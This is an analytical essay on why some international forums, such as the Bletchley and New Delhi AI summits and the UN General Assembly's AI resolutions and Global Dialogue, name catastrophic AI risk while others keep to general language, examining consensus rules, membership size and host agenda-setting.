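# Why some international forums take up catastrophic AI risk while others avoid it

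## What it means for a forum to take up catastrophic AI risk

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published, twenty-eight countries and the European Union acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable AI models, usually called frontier AI. The fourth summit in the series, held in New Delhi in February 2026, ended with a declaration (AI Impact Summit, 2026) that does not mention these models.

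Besides the summits, the UN General Assembly, the G7 and G20 groups of large economies, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the Council of Europe have all produced texts on AI. In some of these forums governments have named the possibility of catastrophe and set up procedures to deal with it, while in others they have kept to phrases such as "safe and trustworthy AI", or raised the subject and then dropped it. A change of participants does not explain the contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi, since at least twenty-seven of the twenty-nine Bletchley participants are also on the AI Impact Summit's list of endorsers.

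### Terms

Catastrophic AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes mass casualties, or harm comparably large and hard to reverse, through misuse, accident or loss of control. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of AI dangers, instead reserves "catastrophic" for risks that reach roughly a tenth of the world's population but leave recovery possible, and "existential" for those from which humanity could never fully recover. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical paper, notes that well-known authors use "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" as near synonyms, and proposes keeping "existential" mainly for human extinction. A threshold of one tenth would exclude an engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people, and diplomats seldom attach numbers to these terms. The definition used here to compare forums therefore sets no numerical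 threshold, and it includes existential risk as the most severe kind of catastrophic risk.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Governments tend to describe this in mild terms. At Bletchley, they wrote of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means the match between what a system pursues and what people want from it.

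Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, so the models it covers change every few months. Some writers use the term more broadly. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by a Beijing-based organisation with Chinese and foreign contributors, includes specialised models, robots and software agents built on frontier models, and sets no threshold of computing power. A frontier company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is one that develops frontier models.

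A forum is any recurring international meeting or organisation in which governments discuss or adopt texts on AI. This definition includes the General Assembly, which has 193 members and a permanent staff, and a summit series that moves from one host to the next. It excludes expert reports themselves. The World Internet Conference's contributors, for example, state that their conclusions do not represent any country's position.

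### Why the word "safety" is a poor guide

Searching a forum's texts for "AI safety" would not show whether it has taken up catastrophic risk, because the phrase is widely used and can refer to anything from engineered pandemics to biased hiring software. Hung (2025), in *Breaking Down AI Safety*, notes that it covers catastrophic and existential risks as well as bias, inequality, privacy, transparency and accountability, and argues that people at international meetings talk past one another as a result. Qiu and Cheng (2026), in *Consensus and legitimation in global AI regulations*, studied forty-seven international normative documents and identified safety as one of three core principles running across them, along with fairness and a human-centred approach.

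Two Washington think tanks read the New Delhi declaration differently. CEPA's *AI Summitry* observes that neither "risk" nor "safety" appears in the text and concludes that growth has displaced safety. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* maintains that safety still had a part in New Delhi, and cites the declaration's sentence on "secure, trustworthy and robust AI". Both are right about the wording, but they disagree over whether security and trustworthiness amount to safety. Neither security nor trustworthiness implies any particular size of harm, so neither term is enough to show that a forum has taken up catastrophic risk.

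### A four-step scale

What can separate forums is a scale of how directly they address severe harm.

| Step | What the text or discussion contains |
|---|---|
| Silent | No reference to dangers from AI or to making it safe |
| General | Only broad words such as "safe", "trustworthy" or "risks" |
| Named | A mention of catastrophic harm, loss of control or misuse that could cause mass casualties |
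| Acted on | A commitment, body or procedure aimed at one of those dangers |

The coding follows three rules. The strongest passage decides the code for the whole text, even if it is one sentence on loss of control in a long document about broadband. Meaning counts for more than vocabulary, so the word "existential" does not count if the speaker is talking about election campaigns. A procedure reaches the top step only if governments have aimed it at catastrophic risk, because many texts recommend testing AI systems without indicating what the testers should look for.

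Each forum gets two ratings on the scale, one for what was on the official agenda or came from invited speakers, and one for the agreed text. The two ratings can differ. In a foreword to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by an international group of experts, the British minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that the New Delhi summit would showcase the report. Someone who read only the summit's programme would think the governments had agreed to more than they did. The declaration does not reveal the planned showcase, and New Delhi rates as general on the adopted text alone.

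### Coding General Assembly resolution 78/265

UN General Assembly resolution 78/265, *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), is a good test because its title refers to safe AI. The United States led the drafting, and fifty-five states sponsored the draft of 11 March 2024. The Assembly adopted it without a vote ten days later, with the backing of more than 120 other states, according to Mishra (2024) in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*.

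The resolution's preamble defines "safe, secure and trustworthy" systems as human-centric, reliable, explainable, ethical, inclusive, respectful of human rights and international law, protective of privacy, oriented to sustainable development, and responsible. None of these criteria concerns the size of a possible harm. The definition also covers only the non-military domain, so the resolution does not cover autonomous weapons or AI in nuclear command.

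The next paragraph of the preamble comes closest to catastrophic risk. In it the Assembly recognised that badly designed or malicious AI could slow progress towards the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, widen digital divides, reinforce bias, damage the integrity of information, undercut human rights and increase the risk of "accidents and compound threats from malicious actors". The passage is coded "general" because the Assembly gave no indication of scale, and "accidents" could include a delivery robot running into a cyclist. A generous coder might choose "named", since accident and misuse are two of the three routes in the definition of catastrophic risk. The code for the whole resolution depends largely on this passage.

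Paragraphs 1 to 4 of the operative part deal with access, infrastructure, finance and help for developing countries. They use the word "safe" many times but name no danger. In paragraph 5, the Assembly called on states to "refrain from or cease" using systems that cannot comply with human rights law or that pose undue risks to human rights. This wording is stronger than in the earlier paragraphs, but it addresses a different harm, so it does not count as action on catastrophic risk.

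Paragraph 6 is the most interesting for the scale because it contains many of the tools that people worried about frontier AI want. The Assembly encouraged states to promote evaluation and testing before deployment, third-party reporting of vulnerabilities, misuse and incidents, and investment in physical and system security. The resolution would have reached the top step if it had tied these tools to biological weapons or runaway systems, but it tied them to "vulnerabilities and risks" in general. The paragraph also covers human oversight, by which it means reviewing automated decisions and offering redress to the people they affect, such as someone whose loan application a machine has turned down. This has little to do with stopping a system that is acting on its own. The only reference to frontier AI is a clause on sharing information about benefits and risks, "including advanced artificial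 intelligence systems".

In the remaining paragraphs, the Assembly encouraged further discussion and asked UN agencies to continue their work within existing mandates. The adopted text is general throughout and created no body or procedure for severe risks.

The discussion is harder to code. SC Media's *UN resolution on AI encourages measures against malicious use* quotes Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador, as telling the General Assembly that AI "poses existential, universal challenges". Her example was deepfakes that could undercut political debate. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, a press summary of the meeting, adds her remark that the world must "govern this technology rather than have it govern us". A word search would code these remarks as "named". But the dangers she described were to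 elections, peace and human rights, and she did not suggest mass casualties, so "general" is the better code. A lenient reader could still defend "named" by citing her remark about technology governing us. Delegates spent most of the rest of the meeting on racial discrimination, and the summary's only other reference to AI concerns racial bias.

### What text analyses have found

*What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey et al., 2026) is the closest thing to a published measurement of how international bodies frame AI. It covers thirteen documents that such bodies issued between January 2018 and August 2025, eight from the EU and the other five from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. A legal researcher coded six of the documents by hand. The team then ran all thirteen through BERTopic, a program that groups sentences by similarity of meaning, and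 experts labelled the resulting clusters.

Hand coding produced 75 concepts, 18 of which appeared in all six documents. The software and its labellers found 100 topics in the EU texts and 58 in the rest, with 26 in common. Outside the EU, the frequent topics were data governance, computing resources, human rights, sustainable development, global cooperation, inclusion and research. The authors merged the results into 157 concepts and sorted those into ten themes. Two themes cover risks and harms, but none is specifically about catastrophic harm. The examples given are discrimination and confidentiality, which organisations can manage themselves, and democracy and human dignity, which they cannot.

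That fits the worked example, but the study is weak evidence on this point. Golpayegani and colleagues were looking for visions of successful AI, not descriptions of disaster. Their sample contains none of the AI summit declarations, the first place one would look for catastrophic language. Their method also favours common topics, because the software needs many similar sentences to form a cluster, while a government can give a warning in one. The sample includes the EU's AI Act, which sets separate duties for general-purpose models that pose systemic risks, but those duties did not emerge as a theme. The absence of a theme is therefore evidence of how much the documents emphasise a topic, and only reading them can establish whether they mention it.

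Boyd and Wilson (2020), in *Existential Risks to Humanity Should Concern International Policymakers*, searched the UN Digital Library for discussions of existential risk and found 97 mentions, 67 of them about nuclear war. The other 30 covered all other threats and existential risk in general. Diplomats at the UN were therefore using the language of existential risk well before ChatGPT, but mostly for a danger that already had its own treaties and committees.

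### When silence is a choice

A low code invites the conclusion that a forum has neglected the subject. That may be wrong for at least two reasons.

Members may be leaving catastrophic AI risk to a body they think better placed to address it. In resolution 78/265, the UN General Assembly looked forward to the final report of the Secretary-General's advisory body on AI and to a planned global digital compact, so some of what the resolution omits could have been due to appear in those documents. One can check this explanation by seeing whether the other body takes up the subject.

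Members may also judge other harms more pressing. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines 35 speeches and statements issued by ten African governments and the African Union between 2023 and 2026, along with the AI strategies of thirteen countries and the Union. All fourteen strategies scored high on development, but on safety six scored low and only two, those of Nigeria and Morocco, scored high. Where safety did come up, it mostly meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and lost jobs, and Iluobe and Selvan found little sustained attention to the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. A government short of electricity and doctors has an obvious reason for these priorities. A forum can still address a danger it ranks low. The contributors to the World Internet Conference's report judged crime, false information and failures of critical systems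 the most pressing concerns, but they also gave catastrophic risk its own category and recommended setting capability thresholds in advance where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

A forum may also be silent because people kept the issue off its agenda. In articles published in 1962 and 1963, the American political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that scholars who studied power by looking at who wins open disputes were missing part of it. They argued that people who benefit from existing arrangements also use rules, procedures and accepted ideas to keep threatening issues from being discussed, and they called this non-decisions. Critics objected that nobody can observe an event that did not take place. The objection has force, so calling a forum's silence a non-decision requires evidence that somebody tried to raise the issue and failed, such as a sentence that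 disappears between two drafts, a refused agenda item, or a delegate's account of an objection.

Iluobe and Selvan make a claim of this type when they reject the idea that African governments treat AI safety simply as a luxury for later. They point out that many of the harms are already present, and they cite research finding that large technology firms influence what governments regard as a priority. Because their own material consists of public statements, it can show which subjects are missing but not who kept them out.

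### Seven explanations and how to tell them apart

Seven explanations for the differences between forums recur in the debate:

1. The more members a forum has, and the more easily one of them can block a text, the closer the wording falls to what the least willing member will accept.
2. The government that hosts or chairs a meeting chooses the theme and writes the first draft, so coverage follows its interests.
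3. Forums take up what their founding task covers and what their permanent staff know how to handle.
4. Catastrophic risk gets onto the agenda where experts who worry about it have a way in, as advisers, authors or speakers.
5. No forum goes further than the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, are prepared to let it.
6. Frontier companies in the room change the outcome, either by bringing their own warnings with them or by steering governments towards voluntary promises.
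7. Coverage rises after a visible incident or a prominent public warning and fades as attention moves on.

Analysts often combine several of these factors. Chatham House, the London think tank, describes UN consensus drafting that risks settling on the lowest common denominator, a deadlock between Washington and Beijing, and companies with far greater resources than their regulators. It thinks durable governance may emerge only in response to a crisis. All of this may be true, but it gives no way to tell which factor made the difference in a particular text.

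Following one forum over time can help explain why its treatment of AI risk changes, provided its rules stay fixed. If the General Assembly moves from general language about AI risk to naming catastrophic risk under the same voting rules and with the same members, those rules cannot explain the change, though they may still explain why it was small. The AI summits allow a similar comparison, with a different host each time. But the American administration also changed between the Seoul summit in 2024 and the Paris summit in 2025, so a shift in tone between them could be due to France, to the United States, or to both.

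Comparing how forums respond to the same event helps identify explanations other than the event itself. An incident, or a publication such as the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, reaches every foreign ministry within days. If one forum responds and another does not, the event alone was not enough to prompt a response, and researchers can then compare the two forums' mandates, membership and access for experts.

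Dates help settle arguments about causes, because a cause has to come before its effect and international texts take shape early. The wording of resolution 78/265 existed ten days before the vote, and by then American diplomats had been negotiating it with other states. An event in the week of adoption could have influenced the speeches but is unlikely to have shaped the text. Drafts, agendas and invitation lists are therefore better evidence of causes than closing ceremonies.

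Comparing these forums cannot separate the explanations as cleanly as an experiment could. If each of the seven explanations is either present or absent, there are 128 possible combinations, and a dozen or so forums can cover at most a dozen of them at any one time. The forums are also not independent, since the same governments sit in many of them, often represented by the same officials, and phrases from one forum's text are reused in another's. Several of the explanations tend to occur together, because small forums tend to be rich and to have American influence and close contact with companies. The comparison also covers only four years, during which the technology changed a great deal.

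A record like this is most useful for refuting sweeping claims. If even one large consensus body has named catastrophic risk, then it is false that such bodies never can. The claim that a shocking incident is always enough to make a forum take up the risk is also false if one forum kept its language unchanged after such an incident. The record cannot show how much each factor contributes or predict what a forum that does not exist yet will do.

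## Membership size and consensus rules

A common explanation for vague wording in an international text is that too many governments had to agree to it. If this is right, the UN General Assembly, with 193 members, will adopt weaker language on catastrophic AI risk than a summit of thirty governments, and the summit will adopt weaker language than the G7, with seven members.

### How one reluctant government shapes a text

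Negotiations at the General Assembly usually start from a draft by one or two governments that lead the talks. Other members propose edits, and the lead governments revise the draft until nobody objects. In 2025 Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on setting up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI. In a letter of 4 June, they told delegations that their new draft was based on members' edits and on "bridging proposals" for points of disagreement (United Nations, 2025).

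Under a consensus rule, a sentence stays in the draft only if every member tolerates it. If one government objects to a sentence on loss of control, the governments that want it can insist and put the whole text at risk, including parts they care about more, or they can drop it and keep the rest. They usually lose less by dropping it, and the objector loses little by holding out. Drafters who have been through this before leave such sentences out from the start, so the record contains no objection.

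The Norwegian political scientist Arild Underdal called this the "law of the least ambitious program" in a 1980 study of fisheries management. If every significant party must agree to a measure, and they judge it only on its own merits, it will go no further than the least enthusiastic party will accept. If governments can vote, or can sign without waiting for the others, a single government can no longer hold back the rest. If they bargain over several issues at once, a reluctant government may accept a sentence it dislikes in exchange for something it wants, such as help building computing centres.

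### The arithmetic

A simple calculation illustrates how much membership size matters. If each member has a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence, independently of the others, the probability that none of the *n* members objects is 0.98 to the power *n*. The last column of the table gives the objection rate at which the sentence would have an even chance of drawing no objections.

| Members | Forum of about this size | Chance that the sentence survives | Objection rate for an even chance |
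|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | G7 | 87% | 9.4% |
| 28 | Countries at Bletchley | 57% | 2.4% |
| 88 | Endorsers at New Delhi | 17% | 0.8% |
| 193 | UN General Assembly | 2% | 0.4% |

The two summit rows are hypothetical, because both summits produced opt-in declarations. In the General Assembly, a sentence can fail even if almost every government accepts it. Each member's chance of objecting would have to fall to about one in 280 for the sentence to have an even chance of adoption.

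The 2% figure is an illustration, not an estimate. Governments also do not decide independently, since many speak through blocs. If the 193 members formed ten blocs, each with a 2% chance of objecting, the sentence would have a 0.98^10, or about 82%, chance of surviving, which is nearly as high as in the G7.

Blocs make agreement easier only if their members already think alike or defer to a few leading states. If a bloc of nineteen members objects whenever any one of them does, it tolerates the sentence only about 68% of the time, and the chance that ten such blocs all tolerate it is back down to 2%.

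Blocs simplify negotiations, but their members don't always act together, as a General Assembly meeting on 12 February 2026 showed. According to the United Nations press summary *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*, Cyprus spoke for the European Union's 27 members and fifteen other states, and Uruguay spoke for the Group of 77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries. But China and Iran also made their own statements, and Ukraine, which had joined the European statement, abstained in the vote. The number of separate actors in real negotiations is probably somewhere between ten and 193.

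The calculation also leaves out the fact that some government has to propose a sentence before anyone can object to it. The chance that the sentence appears in the final text is the chance that somebody proposes it multiplied by the chance that it then survives. If no government cares enough to propose a sentence on loss of control, the size of the forum makes no difference. The final text looks the same whether a sentence was blocked or never proposed, so drafts and national statements are especially important for testing this explanation.

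### Ways around a dissenter

If each of 193 member governments has a 2% chance of objecting to a sentence, about four will object on average. Under a consensus rule, any one of them can have the sentence removed. Under majority voting, the other 189 outvote them and the sentence stays. With an opt-in declaration, the four don't sign and the other 189 sign the text unchanged.

Opt-in declarations and majority voting both avoid the need for consensus, but each has drawbacks. The governments that stay out of an opt-in declaration may be the ones whose companies build frontier AI. No single government can block the text, but a host who wants many signatures still has a reason to soften it. Majority voting achieves less than it seems to, because General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations. An outvoted government can ignore them, and much of their weight comes from the breadth of their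 support.

Consensus in the General Assembly is therefore a practice that members value, not a legal requirement. Any member can ask for a vote, but no single member can stop a majority from winning it. When the United States asked for a vote at the February meeting, Mexico and Uruguay, the latter speaking for the Group of 77, both said they regretted it. Underdal's law applies to the Assembly only as long as members prefer weakening a text to voting on it.

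### The Global Digital Compact and resolution 79/325

The Global Digital Compact is an agreement on digital cooperation. The General Assembly adopted it on 22 September 2024 as an annex to the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on reforming the UN. Russia had proposed a late amendment to the Pact on non-interference in domestic affairs. The Assembly voted 143 to 7, with 15 abstentions, not to consider it, and then adopted the Pact without a vote. The seven governments could not change a "consensus" text once most of the others had decided to go ahead. In the Compact, members agreed to establish the Scientific Panel and start the Global Dialogue. They tied neither decision to catastrophic harm, and the Compact rates as general.

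Members spent January to August 2025 working out what the two bodies would do. The result was the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), better known as resolution 79/325. Several drafts are public, so readers can see what members removed and added.

Spain and Costa Rica circulated a first version, called the zero draft, in March; *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), a white paper by researchers at Oxford and elsewhere, dates it to the 19th. The International Chamber of Commerce quoted from it in its comments (ICC, 2025). The zero draft tasked the Panel with assessing the "opportunities, risks, capabilities, and impacts" of AI. The word "capabilities" was gone by June and did not return. People who worry about loss of control would regret this, because they want to measure what systems can do before any harm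 occurs. But the deletion may have been only a minor edit, since "risks" stayed in and a panel can hardly assess the risks of AI without looking at its capabilities. The drafts do not show who wanted the word removed.

The proposed institutional structure also became smaller. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*, a note by a civil-society project that follows digital diplomacy, describes a 15 May draft that included a "Plenary on AI". The plenary would have elected half of a twenty-member committee to appoint the Panel. Neither body appears in the next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), sent with the letter of 4 June.

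Successive drafts planned a more ambitious political outcome, but the adopted text scaled it back. Under the June draft, members would have added a chapter on AI governance to the 2027 review of the Compact. The next revision provided for consultations on an AI governance resolution, as CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* notes. The fourth revision, which the United Nations published on 17 July, provided for intergovernmental negotiations on a declaration. The adopted text provides only for consultations "to agree on common understandings", as an input to the review. Underdal's law predicts this last change, from a declaration to an input.

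Other provisions became stronger under the same practice. The June draft encouraged candidates for the Panel to disclose conflicts of interest, and by July the draft required them to. The Panel's updates to the Assembly increased from one a year to as many as two. The biggest addition concerned developing countries. The June list of subjects for the Dialogue gave "capacity gaps" only those two words, but in the adopted text the item runs to forty-one words and covers access to AI applications, high-performance computing and skills. The item on safety kept the same wording from June to August, "the development of safe, secure and trustworthy" AI systems. The position of the least willing member cannot alone explain why some passages gained force while others lost it. Bargaining across issues explains this better.

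Neither the June draft nor the July draft mentions catastrophic harm, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, so members had no such language to remove in the last weeks of the talks. Spain and Costa Rica may have left it out because they expected objections. It is equally possible that nobody asked for it.

The clause limiting the two bodies to non-military AI is the clearest case of members narrowing the subject. In the June draft, "non-military" only describes what the Compact covers. Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* lists an explicit clarification on this point among the changes of 24 June. In that version, which the United Nations also published, the resolution itself "focuses on" non-military AI. By July the clause also limited the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the Assembly adopted it in that form. The clause excludes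 military systems, as resolution 78/265 does. It does not exclude a terrorist group using a chatbot to design a pathogen, or a commercial system that escapes its developer's control, so it cannot explain why the resolution mentions neither.

The clause is also weak evidence of a veto on military AI as a subject. The UN General Assembly had already dealt with military AI in a separate resolution, 79/239 of December 2024, which refers to potential risks to international peace and security. In September 2025, members divided AI between two meetings. The Security Council held an open debate the day before the Assembly launched the Global Dialogue. Klare (2025), in *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, reports that speakers at the Council called for controls on military uses, while the Assembly's meeting dealt with social, economic and scientific questions.

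The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on AI, without a vote on 26 August 2025. *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United Nations' press summary of that meeting, reports that the United States asked for a recorded vote the same morning on a routine text about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The United States cast the only vote against that text. Consensus requires only that states tolerate a resolution. American diplomats were evidently willing to break consensus that day, but they let the AI resolution through.

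The resolution counts as general because it created a body to study risks and a forum to discuss safe AI, but the Assembly aimed neither at catastrophic harm. The speeches at its adoption also count as general. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, discussed access and development, and Denmark, speaking for the European Union, discussed human rights and the Panel's scientific independence.

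### The vote on the Scientific Panel

The United States objected when the Panel's forty members came up for appointment. Under resolution 79/325, the Secretary-General recommends a list of names and the General Assembly appoints them. On 12 February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote and declared its "strong objection" to the Panel "as currently constituted". Its representative called the Panel and the Global Dialogue a significant overreach of the UN's mandate.

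The Assembly appointed all forty by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Ukraine said it supported the Panel but had serious reservations about the expert Russia had nominated, because of his links to Russian institutions.

Under a strict consensus rule, either of the two opponents could have stopped the appointments. The vote therefore affected coverage of catastrophic risk, since the Panel's preliminary report and its co-chair's warnings of catastrophic harm reached governments in Geneva five months later. But members were voting on a list of people, not on language about catastrophic risk, and the opponents' stated reasons did not concern such language. The vote shows that a large majority will override a powerful dissenter to get a scientific body, but it is unknown whether the same majority would do so to get stronger language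 on frontier AI.

### The first Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was open to all 193 UN member states, and delegations from 163 countries took part, according to the event's official UN page, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists the four themes on the agenda: the opportunities and implications of AI; bridging the AI divide; safe, secure and trustworthy AI; and human rights and human oversight.

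The Dialogue rates as "named" on what was discussed, because delegates and guests heard about catastrophic risk. *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (Kawamori, 2026), a preview by the UN's own news service, put the question of avoiding such harm "at the heart" of the meeting. The Panel presented its report in plenary, and its co-chair Yoshua Bengio warned, in a statement the UN published, that science cannot currently rule out catastrophic harm from AI acting alone or in malicious hands. UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities, which IISD, a sustainable-development institute, lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. He also renewed his call for controls on autonomous weapons, even though resolution 79/325 excludes military AI from the Dialogue.

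The session on safety had a more modest subject, because the organisers had combined safety with interoperability, the ability of different countries' rules to work together. The United Nations' *Thematic discussion 3*, an unofficial machine transcript, opens with a facilitator comparing national AI laws to plugs and voltages that need adapters. Much of the discussion then covers shared definitions, testing and incident reports. Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition, did call for precautionary action on "the most severe risks" and recalled Guterres's request for common baselines for frontier systems. Neither Finlay nor Guterres, a UN official, speaks for a government.

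Each Dialogue produces a summary by its two co-chairs, in this case the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, sets out the four areas in which the co-chairs saw "emerging convergence":

- AI holds promise for development, provided that governments weigh its opportunities against its risks and build capacity as well as access.
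- Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, matter throughout the life of an AI system.
- No government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of these mentions catastrophic harm, loss of control or mass-casualty misuse, so any conclusions the Dialogue agreed on rate as general.

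The consensus explanation predicts a gap between frank speeches and a bland outcome, since speakers don't need anyone else's approval. Yet no government had to approve this document. The co-chairs wrote it themselves and could have recorded the warnings as a fifth point. Instead, they organised it around convergence, which excluded subjects on which delegations differed or most said nothing, much as a consensus rule would have.

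CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes a request that the summary include red lines, among them a ban on AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That wording would have counted as naming catastrophic risk, but it does not appear among the four areas of convergence. This comes closer to a non-decision, in Bachrach and Baratz's sense, than anything in the drafts of resolution 79/325, because civil society did raise the issue. However, the co-chairs may have left it out because they heard too few governments take it up.

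### Consensus problem or different priorities?

The organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before Geneva. According to the UN's press release, carried by the South African news site IT-Online, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, and most other groups put safety first. Capacity-building means helping countries acquire the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI.

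The consultation suggests that most governments did not put safety first, which weakens the explanation that consensus rules let a handful of them block it. Governments answered for themselves, without needing anyone's consent, and as a group they still ranked another subject higher. Majority voting would not obviously have changed the outcome either. The Group of 77 has 134 members, more than two thirds of the Assembly, and its central demand has been capacity-building.

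The result is weaker evidence than it looks, though. The form, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its submission, asked respondents to choose up to four of the seven subjects in resolution 79/325. A government could choose both capacity-building and safety, and the ranking presumably reflects how many respondents chose each one. The ranking does not show how large the gap between the two was, and a government that ranks safety second has not objected to it.

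On the form, "safety" also meant the broad category of safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global Digital Justice Forum cited growing evidence of AI harms as its reason for choosing safety. In the Global South Alliance's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), civil-society groups asked for agreed red lines around uses that endanger human rights, democracy and society. Catastrophic risk may have been a small part of what the non-governmental groups meant by safety, so the split does not set governments against people who fear catastrophe.

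National statements in Geneva offer a second test, since they also needed no outside approval. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on *EJIL: Talk!*, the blog of the *European Journal of International Law*, found that the European Union, Australia and Uruguay invoked human rights, while Japan, Türkiye and the Group of 77 did not. Speakers said very little about which forum should keep AI development from becoming a danger to peace or security. *Dialogue as Governance* identified access to AI technology as the recurring theme and as an area where commitments were possible. If many governments had wanted to name catastrophic risk and only the need for consensus had stopped them, they could have named it in their own statements. However, the Group of 77's statement is itself a compromise among 134 countries, and may hide the views of members who would have gone further.

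When the General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, Iraq's delegate, speaking for the Group of 77, argued that AI could transform public services, education and health, but only if access was fair and existing divides did not widen. He added that the Group had shown "considerable flexibility" in the negotiations, but that this did not mean it had retreated on capacity-building. China urged the Panel to treat capacity-building as a "core issue" when the Assembly appointed it, and Iran wanted developing countries to benefit from impartial scientific guidance.

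This reflects a very uneven distribution of the technology. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) points to the concentration of advanced chips, computing infrastructure and AI capabilities in the United States and China. Costa Rica's co-chair of the safety session said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. The co-chair added that the United States held about 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters and China another 15%, and that Africa attracted 3% of the world's investment in data centres in 2024.

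She concluded from these numbers that countries with the most computing power have more influence over which risks anyone measures, which tests count and which languages the tests cover. AI models often behave less safely in languages with little digital data. She also cited the Panel's finding that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no meaningful part in the main international discussions on AI governance. On this view, capacity comes first because a country without it cannot check whether a system is safe and has to take its developers' word for it. Iluobe and Selvan found a different position in African strategies, which rated development high and seldom discussed frontier systems, but both positions lead a government to select the same option.

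Some critics of the argument come from its own side. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* objects to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, which it sees in the decision to put capacity ahead of safety and human rights on the agenda. It accepts that these topics matter to the Global South, but argues that they obscure who profits from the spread of a "brittle and risky technology".

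Overall, the evidence points more to a real difference in priorities than to a majority blocked by the consensus practice. That practice still has a marginal effect, and probably helps explain why the planned declaration shrank. But no government seems to have been willing to fight for a sentence on loss of control, and changing the voting rules would not solve that problem.

### Where headcounts mislead

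A small membership does not in itself make plain language likely. BRICS, a group of large emerging economies with about ten members, has kept its AI texts general, although the formula gives a sentence about a four-in-five chance of acceptance in a group that size. The G7 is also small, but its members are all rich democracies with close ties to Washington, so any one of them is less likely to object to what the others want. When they agree on strong wording, it is hard to tell whether the reason is the group's small size or its members' similar views.

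A large membership does not rule out plain language either. In 1978 the General Assembly, which then had 149 members, adopted by consensus the final document of its first special session on disarmament. The document warned that nuclear weapons threatened humanity with self-extinction. If each member had a 2% chance of objecting to a given sentence, that sentence would have had about a 5% chance of being adopted. The most likely reason the warning passed is that hardly any government disputed the danger by then. The formula treats the probability of an objection as fixed, but it depends on the subject and can fall as governments become familiar with that subject.

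The contrast between Bletchley and New Delhi also counts against the explanation. Both summits produced opt-in declarations, so no dissenter could have blocked stronger wording in New Delhi. The drafters may have softened the text to attract more endorsers, but that would have been the host's choice, not an effect of the rules.

Discussion in the General Assembly has also shifted while its membership and procedures stayed the same. According to Klare, delegates at the launch of the Global Dialogue in September 2025 praised AI's economic and medical promise and warned of misinformation and threats to human rights, which counts as general discussion. By July 2026, speakers at the Dialogue were raising catastrophic harm. However, the Panel had also started work between the two meetings.

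The second Dialogue will test the consensus explanation better than the first. It takes place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, with the ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea as co-chairs. Resolution 79/325 requires them to hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. Governments will then have to consent to a text, which they did not have to do at the first Dialogue in Geneva. If some of them propose a sentence on catastrophic risk and it is dropped during the consultations, that will be the kind of evidence the explanation has so far lacked.

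## Hosts and chairs who set the agenda

The summits at Bletchley and New Delhi had the same opt-in rule and many of the same participants, but different hosts. If hosts set the agenda, coverage of catastrophic AI risk should rise and fall with the host's interest in it, even if the same delegations attend.

### What a chair can do

Governments give a chair some control over a negotiation because they negotiate badly without one. Jonas Tallberg (2006), in *Formal Leadership in Multilateral Negotiations*, describes three ways talks fail. With many parties and issues, the agenda becomes too crowded or too thin to work with. Governments hide what they would accept, so they may miss a deal that suits all of them. A group of states also cannot deal with outsiders unless somebody speaks for it. States therefore let the chair manage the agenda, broker compromises and represent the group.

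Hosts and chairs gain power from their roles. The chair decides the order of the talks, how often delegates meet, and whether they work from competing proposals or a single text. The chair also decides who speaks and sums up the results. Governments tell the chair in private what they would accept, so the chair knows more about their positions than any other participant. Tallberg assumes that chairs will use this power and information for their own ends as well as the group's.

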